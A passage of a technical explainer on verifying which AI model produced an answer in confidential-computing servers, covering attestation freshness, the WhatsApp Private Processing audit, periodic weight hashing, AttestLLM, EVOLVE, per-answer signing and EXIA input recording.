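At the time of the audit, Meta was also working on a proposal to package its applications separately from the VM's base image. This was meant to keep the applications from having to wait for the VM's build and measurement process, and to spare outside reviewers from examining the whole system again after each change. The auditors pointed out a new risk that an application that broke out of its container could make the VM's attestation agent report false measurements for the containers. A fully closed image avoids this by measuring everything at launch.

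Outside inspection can also be delayed because publishing a new image can reveal the flaw it fixes before every server has it. Apple gives itself until 90 days after logging a release, or until the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner, to publish the software. Researchers may therefore be examining a release that has handled requests for weeks. Trail of Bits suggested that when Meta has to hold back an image, an independent reviewer under contract should examine the changes and publish the result.

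Faults are also harder to diagnose, because only logs and metrics that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave one of its nodes. This protects users, but engineers facing an unexpected fault may find that the metric they need wasn't recorded. Adding it takes another release, and the fault may not recur.

Engineers can try to reproduce the fault with artificial prompts on a copy of the server that has debugging enabled. Clients will not send the copy real data because its measurement is different. This approach works for many ordinary bugs, but less well for faults that depend on heavy traffic, a particular GPU or the exact text of a user's prompt.

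**Emergency access** is the hardest thing for an operator to give up. In most data centres, a few administrators can log in to any machine during an outage. Apple rules this out even for severe incidents, because such access is very difficult to limit while in use and criminals try to steal the administrators' credentials. The rule now also has to work on other companies' premises. In June 2026, Apple (2026) announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, in collaboration with Google and NVIDIA.

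Without emergency access, operators can do little with a faulty server except shut it down and start another. That is often the quickest fix for an ordinary crash, but after a suspected break-in it destroys the evidence in the VM's encrypted memory. On an Apple node, a full restart also makes the data volume unreadable. The operator gets back a machine in a known state, but may never find out whether an intruder had changed the model, or which answers came from the altered model.

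## Tying each answer to the attested model

Even when a server loads only committed weights and ignores every unmeasured setting, a client may not know which model wrote a particular answer. Suppose the client checks an attestation report at 10:00, sends a prompt at 10:05 and receives an answer at 10:06. To conclude that model A wrote it, the client has to know that

- the machine signed the report recently,
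- the connection ends inside that machine, and
- A computed the answer there.

Standard protocols can establish how recent a report is and where a connection ends. Evidence about the computation itself is harder to get and comes mostly from research prototypes.

### Fresh reports

A report is fresh if the machine signed it recently enough for the client's purposes. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, describes three ways to check this. (The IETF is the body that writes internet standards.)

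| Method | What the machine signs with its measurements | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The current time | It needs a clock that an attacker can't set |
| Nonce | An unpredictable number the verifier has just sent | It takes an extra round trip, and the verifier has to remember each nonce |
| Epoch ID | A value that a third party sends to everyone at intervals | An attacker can delay the values |

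Timestamps are awkward for confidential VMs because many protected environments have no clock of their own and would have to trust the host's. Nonces need no clock. The verifier chooses a number that nobody could have signed beforehand, so the signature must be newer than the request. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes nonces as the common choice in current attestation technology.

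Epoch IDs suit a service with many clients, because one report can serve all of them until the next ID arrives, but they set a looser limit on a report's age. If a new ID goes out every ten minutes and clients accept both the current and previous IDs, a report can be almost 20 minutes old. An attacker who delays the IDs sent to a client can make it accept a report from before a break-in.

With any of these methods, the machine can change just after it signs. The IETF document acknowledges this and aims only to make the interval short enough for the verifier to accept.

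#### A new signature on an old measurement

The measurement in a fresh report may itself be old. Its age has two parts:

age of measurement = time since signing + time from measurement to signing

A nonce limits only how long ago the report was signed. If a VM launched 30 days ago, a report signed today still contains a 30-day-old launch measurement. Requesting a new report every minute renews only the signature.

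IETF suggests a stricter test for verifiers who care about this:

time since the nonce was sent + time from measurement to signing < limit

The report in the example fails a one-hour limit. The verifier can measure the time since it sent the nonce, but it has to rely on the attested machine for the time between measurement and signing.

A client can tell from the age of a launch measurement how long an attacker has had to change something since, though an old measurement is not a fault in itself. The same is true of a hash of the weights that the loader computed at start-up and has repeated ever since.

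### Old reports on WhatsApp

Before its launch, WhatsApp's Private Processing had no freshness check. Trail of Bits found that the system's attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client, and rated the problem high severity.

To exploit it, an attacker would have had to break into one confidential VM once, for example by extracting its connection keys through a side channel (an indirect leak such as timing). The attacker could then have saved the keys and the VM's attestation report, set up a server anywhere, and presented the report to every phone that connected. Phones would have accepted it because the signature was genuine, the measurement was the expected one, and the attacker held the right keys. Keys stolen from one session normally expose only that session, but these would have worked against later users indefinitely.

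The fake server would not have needed a confidential VM or an approved model. The phone's checks on the software, the weights and the transparency log would all have succeeded, but they would have applied to a machine that was no longer involved.

Meta now includes the connection's *client_random* in every report. The client sends this random value when it opens a connection with TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted connections. A saved report contains the value from an earlier connection, so the phone rejects it.

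Trail of Bits recommends that designers of such protocols go further and attest a value derived from the handshake transcript, the full exchange of messages that sets up the connection. One reason to prefer this is that *client_random* covers only the client's contribution. Suppose an attacker has stolen a private key that the genuine server still uses. A phone connects to the attacker and sends its random value. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine server, sends the same value, and receives a new report containing it, which the phone would accept. A report tied to the transcript would fail, because the genuine server contributes its own random values, so the two connections have different transcripts. Meta's current design makes this attack harder by generating a new key pair for each session.

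### Where the connection ends

A nonce shows that some genuine machine signed a report just now. It doesn't rule out a gateway that forwards the nonce and the report but sends the prompt elsewhere. The usual defence is to put a key in the report:

1. The client sends a nonce.
2. The measured software generates a key pair inside the VM and puts a hash of the nonce and the public key in the report's free field.
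3. The client checks the report and recomputes the hash.
4. The client sends its prompt over a connection that only the holder of the private key can complete.

The gateway can still forward the report, but it can't read the prompt or forge a reply, because the private key never leaves the VM's protected memory.

This establishes where the encrypted connection ends, but the measured software there may forward the prompt to other machines, as WhatsApp's orchestrator does by design. A client therefore has to learn from the software's code where prompts can go and what checks the software makes on those machines.

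A connection can also stay open after its attestation evidence has gone stale. If a client checks a report at 09:00 and keeps the connection open until 17:00, its last prompt relies on a report that is eight hours old. The IETF warns relying parties to stop using a result once it is older than their limit, even mid-connection.

A client can get better evidence if the measured loader records every load in a runtime register. The client requests one report before the prompt and another after the answer. Because the register can't return to an earlier value, matching values in the two reports mean that the loader recorded no new model between them, including while the answer was being generated.

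They still don't show which of several loaded models handled the prompt, or whether an intruder overwrote weights in memory.

### Repeated checks

One response to changes in memory is to rehash the weights while the server runs. This detects model B only if B is in memory during the check.

Suppose an attacker replaces A with B for 90 seconds and then restores A. A checker hashes the weights at random moments, on average once every ten minutes, and the chance of a check in the next second is always the same, however long ago the last one was. The number of checks during the swap then follows a Poisson distribution with mean 90/600 = 0.15, and

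P(at least one check during the swap) = 1 − e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.14

The attacker escapes detection about 86% of the time. Other schedules with the same average do at most slightly better, and some do much worse:

| Schedule | Chance of detecting the swap |
|---|---|
| Random, with a constant chance of a check | 14% |
| Exactly every ten minutes, at times the attacker doesn't know | 15% |
| Exactly every ten minutes, at times the attacker knows | 0% |
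| Random gaps of 5 to 15 minutes, when the attacker can see each check | 0% |

The last schedule fails because the attacker can start the swap right after a check, knowing that no other check will come for five minutes. An attacker who controls the host may well be able to detect a check, since the host carries the server's network traffic and can measure how busy the machine is.

With the constant-chance schedule, the chance of detection depends on the total time B spends in memory. Twenty swaps of 90 seconds add up to half an hour, and the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. Repeated checks are therefore fairly good at catching an operator who saves money by serving B for hours a week, but poor at catching someone who wants to alter a single answer.

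Detecting one 90-second swap with 95% probability would require a check every 30 seconds on average. But the system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* needs about a minute to hash a model of seven to nine billion parameters, so it could not run full hashes that often. The calculation also assumes that each check is instantaneous. If a check takes a minute, an attacker who notices it starting may have time to restore weights that have not yet been hashed.

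A hardware fault is easier to catch than an attacker because the checks don't have to be unpredictable. If a bit of a weight flips in GPU memory and stays flipped, the next hash of that memory will be wrong whenever it runs. Any answers the server gave between the flip and that check will still have come from altered weights.

### Checking a few layers at a time

Checking only part of a model takes less computation, which makes frequent checks more practical. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that run on phones and similar devices. The system is meant to protect the device's maker from resellers who might replace the installed model, by stopping any other model from running.

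The model runs in the device's ordinary software, outside protected memory. Before shipping the device, the maker slightly adjusts the weights so that each layer carries a watermark. When a layer processes certain secret inputs, a secret matrix converts its output into a fixed pattern of bits, averaging 20 bits per layer. Layers whose outputs reach higher peaks get fewer bits, because changing them would reduce the model's quality more.

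The device then repeats these steps while it generates text:

1. After every 100 tokens, a timer in a protected environment starts a check.
2. The protected environment picks a few layers at random and copies them into its own memory.
3. It runs each copied layer on the stored secret inputs and compares the resulting bits with the expected pattern.
4. If any bit is wrong, it stops the model and resets the device.

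Let *L* be the number of layers, *t* the number that an attacker has altered, and *k* the number checked each time. After *r* checks, the chance that none has touched an altered layer is

P(evade) = [ C(*L* − *t*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*) ]^*r*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers, four of them altered and four checked each time, a single check misses the change 61% of the time. A conversation of 1,000 tokens brings ten checks, and the chance of missing it every time falls to 0.7%. If the attacker alters only one layer, the same formula gives 31% after ten checks. An answer of 100 tokens gets only one check, so short answers have little protection.

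Zhang and colleagues tested models from one to 15 billion parameters on an Arm processor. Every layer passed in the watermarked models and failed in the same models without watermarks. When they fine-tuned four layers of a Llama model, those four failed and the other 28 passed. Generating a token took 8% to 9% longer on average, while running the whole model in protected memory would have taken roughly six to seven times as long.

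The formula assumes that the altered layers stay in place. The checks choose layers unpredictably but run at fixed intervals, so an attacker who could change the weights after each check and restore them before the next would evade every one. To counter this, the system watches the memory pages that hold the model and blocks the model if they change. It is meant to catch an added adapter in the same way. This defence relies on the device's operating system to report the state of those pages accurately.

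An intruder on a model server might control the operating system. The watermark is also a looser test than a hash. Changing any bit of the weights changes the hash, but a small change might leave the layer's output on the secret inputs close enough to give the same pattern. The result of each check stays on the device, so a remote client would need a signed report of it.

### Proof of execution

Even a perfect check of the weights would not show that a machine used them to produce a given answer. Proof of execution is meant to show this by giving a verifier evidence that a requested operation ran and that only its latest run wrote the output. Researchers developed the idea, like RATA's record of memory changes, mainly for microcontrollers, and often relied on added hardware.

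A confidential VM has no such hardware inside it. The processor shields the whole VM from the host but does not separate one program from another within it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, use software instead. Their system, EVOLVE, runs on Intel TDX and works as follows:

1. **Rewriting the program.** When the operator compiles the application, EVOLVE replaces almost every instruction that writes to memory with a call to a monitor. The exceptions are writes to local variables on the stack, which lies in a separate range of addresses. It treats indirect calls, where the program works out at runtime which function to jump to, in the same way.
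2. **Launch.** The monitor is part of the VM's virtual firmware, so the launch measurement covers it. The firmware then measures the rewritten application, including its models.
3. **Request.** A client sends the choice of model, an input and a random challenge. The monitor stores the input in a protected area and notes which model's code may write the output.
4. **Execution.** The model runs, and the monitor checks each write and indirect call against a map of the VM's memory.
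5. **Report.** The monitor puts the input, the output, four status flags and the challenge into the report's free field, and the hardware signs them.

Because the field holds only 64 bytes, a long prompt and answer would have to go in as hashes.

| Flag | Starts at | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | Becomes 1 when the monitor starts the requested model |
| Finish | 0 | Becomes 1 when the model's code returns |
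| Memory writes | 1 | Becomes 0 if the application writes to the stored input, the monitor or the flags, or if code outside the requested model writes to the output |
| Indirect calls | 1 | Becomes 0 if a call enters the monitor's area anywhere but an approved entry point, or enters another model's code |

The client accepts the answer only if all four flags are 1. The paper's main text and appendix disagree on whether the monitor also blocks an outside write to the output, but in both the flag becomes 0.

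Models often share a library that does the arithmetic. The monitor treats this library as part of the requested model while that model runs, then detaches it. If the monitor counted the library as outside code, every legitimate answer would fail.

Suppose a VM holds a large model A and a small model B, and the client asks for A. An attacker corrupts a function pointer so that the program jumps to B's code. The indirect-call flag becomes 0. If B's code then writes the output, the memory flag becomes 0 too. A key tied to the session could not reveal this substitution, because both models are in the same attested VM.

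The monitor's security depends partly on the processor and compiler keeping code read-only, preventing data from being executed, and stopping attackers from altering return addresses or jumping into the middle of a function. Chantasantitam and colleagues used machine-checked proofs in the language F\* to verify the functions that decide whether an access is allowed, but they did not verify the rest of the monitor.

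#### A write to the model's own weights

EVOLVE's rules protect the input, the output, the monitor and the flags, but not the weights. If an attacker makes the application overwrite A's weights, the monitor checks each write's destination against the protected areas, finds no violation and allows the write. A's code then runs on the altered weights and writes the output, as it should. All four flags are 1, and the launch measurement still covers the original weights.

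Chantasantitam and colleagues list the replacement of weights after measurement among the attacks that motivate their work, but they do not test it. The attack would need the weights to be in writable memory, because the processor would block writes to pages that the page tables mark as read-only.

Redirecting a read could have the same effect. The shared library for neural networks takes a model's weights as data when it runs. If an attacker changed the pointer to A's weights, the library might read B's weights while the monitor still counted the library as part of A. The monitor checks writes and indirect calls, but not reads.

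The first problem looks fixable, because the monitor already receives every instrumented write and could treat the requested model's weights as another protected area. A redirected read would be harder to stop. The monitor would have to protect the pointers too, or check where the library reads from, and programs that run neural networks read far more than they write.

#### The cost, and the distance to a GPU server

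Chantasantitam and colleagues measured EVOLVE on small classifiers, with a small and a large version of each for five datasets. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. In the worst case, they took 3.73 times as long. But these models answer so quickly that no request became more than 1.9 milliseconds slower.

The difference between the two kinds of model comes from how often they write. Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, whatever the model, so a million would add about half a second. A decision tree makes few writes because it mostly reads and compares. A neural network writes the results of each layer, and one that does little arithmetic between writes spends most of its time in the monitor. Indirect calls take longer as the number of models grows, from 0.8 microseconds each with two models to 2.9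 with ten.

The largest model in the tests took up 29 MB. A server with a large language model differs in more than size:

- **The operating system.** The prototype runs its application directly on the firmware, but NVIDIA's drivers need a kernel. Rewriting the kernel's writes as well would be slow, and because the kernel controls the page tables, fixed address ranges would no longer keep the models apart.
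- **The GPU.** EVOLVE rewrites instructions for the main processor. It cannot see writes that the GPU makes to its own memory, which is where a served model's weights are and where nearly all of its computation takes place.
- **Batches.** The monitor authorises one model for one request at a time. An engine such as vLLM processes many prompts together, sometimes with different adapters.

Chantasantitam and colleagues name llama.cpp, a program that can run language models on an ordinary processor, as a possible next step. Supporting GPUs, they say, would require extending the monitor's policy to the device. EVOLVE is therefore good evidence that software can provide proof of execution inside a confidential VM, but it doesn't yet cover GPU servers, where such proof is most needed.

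### Signing each answer

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a cheaper method that already works with a GPU. Several parties share a language model in a TDX VM with an NVIDIA H100. Besides hashing the weights once at start-up (the base model and its adapter together), the software generates a signing key in protected memory, and one hardware report vouches for that key. For each answer, the software then signs

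hash( system prompt, input commitments, model measurement, answer ), nonce

The model measurement is the signed hash from start-up. A client who knows the expected hash can check that the signed statement links A to this answer and this request, so a signature made for one answer cannot be reused for another. In tests on document question answering, signing with this key added 0.003% to 0.005% to the running time, while requesting a new hardware report each time added 0.07% to 0.13%.

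One hardware report can also cover a whole batch if the hardware signs the root of a Merkle tree built over each party's request and answer. In a batch of 64 answers, each party needs six hashes to connect its answer to the root, and these hashes do not reveal what the other parties asked.

In this system, a second model checks each of the main model's answers for private information. If it finds any, a third inference rewrites the answer before the client sees it. The software signs separate statements for the check and the rewrite. A client who looked only at the main model's hash would attribute the rewritten text to the wrong step.

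The signature is weaker evidence than EVOLVE's flags in one respect, because it shows only that the measured software linked A to the answer, and the client has to trust that the link is correct. If an intruder replaces the weights in memory after start-up, the software will keep signing the old hash. An intruder who takes over the software can sign any answer as A's, and one who steals the signing key can do so from another machine. The paper's argument that its method leaves no gap between check and use applies to the parties' inputs, not the weights.

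Signing each answer is probably the most practical option for a GPU server today. It makes clear which answer the evidence belongs to and adds almost no overhead. It doesn't protect against a loader that accepts the wrong model or an engine that an attacker can take over.

### Recording every input

Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, presented in February 2026, try to catch such a takeover at its start. They reason that attacks which corrupt a program's memory begin with data that someone sends into it. Their system therefore records all data that enters the program from outside. On AMD machines, the recorder runs at the VM's most privileged level, where a compromised application can't reach it. It hashes each input *e* before the application receives it and updates a running value:

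new value = H( old value, *e* )

This is much like extending a runtime register. The user computes the same value from the inputs the program should have received and compares the two. If the host has added, removed, altered or reordered an input, the values differ and the user rejects the result. Model weights that arrive from outside are inputs too, so loading model B should also change the value.

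The slowdown was moderate in most of the tests. Training a small GPT-2 model took 0.47% longer, and running AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, took between 0.5% and 2.6% longer.

The method works only if the verifier knows every input. Huang and colleagues limit it to public data, programs with a single user, and groups whose members share their inputs. A client with a confidential VM to itself could meet this condition. On a shared model server, the value would also depend on other customers' prompts. The client isn't allowed to see those prompts, and any one of them could take over the engine.
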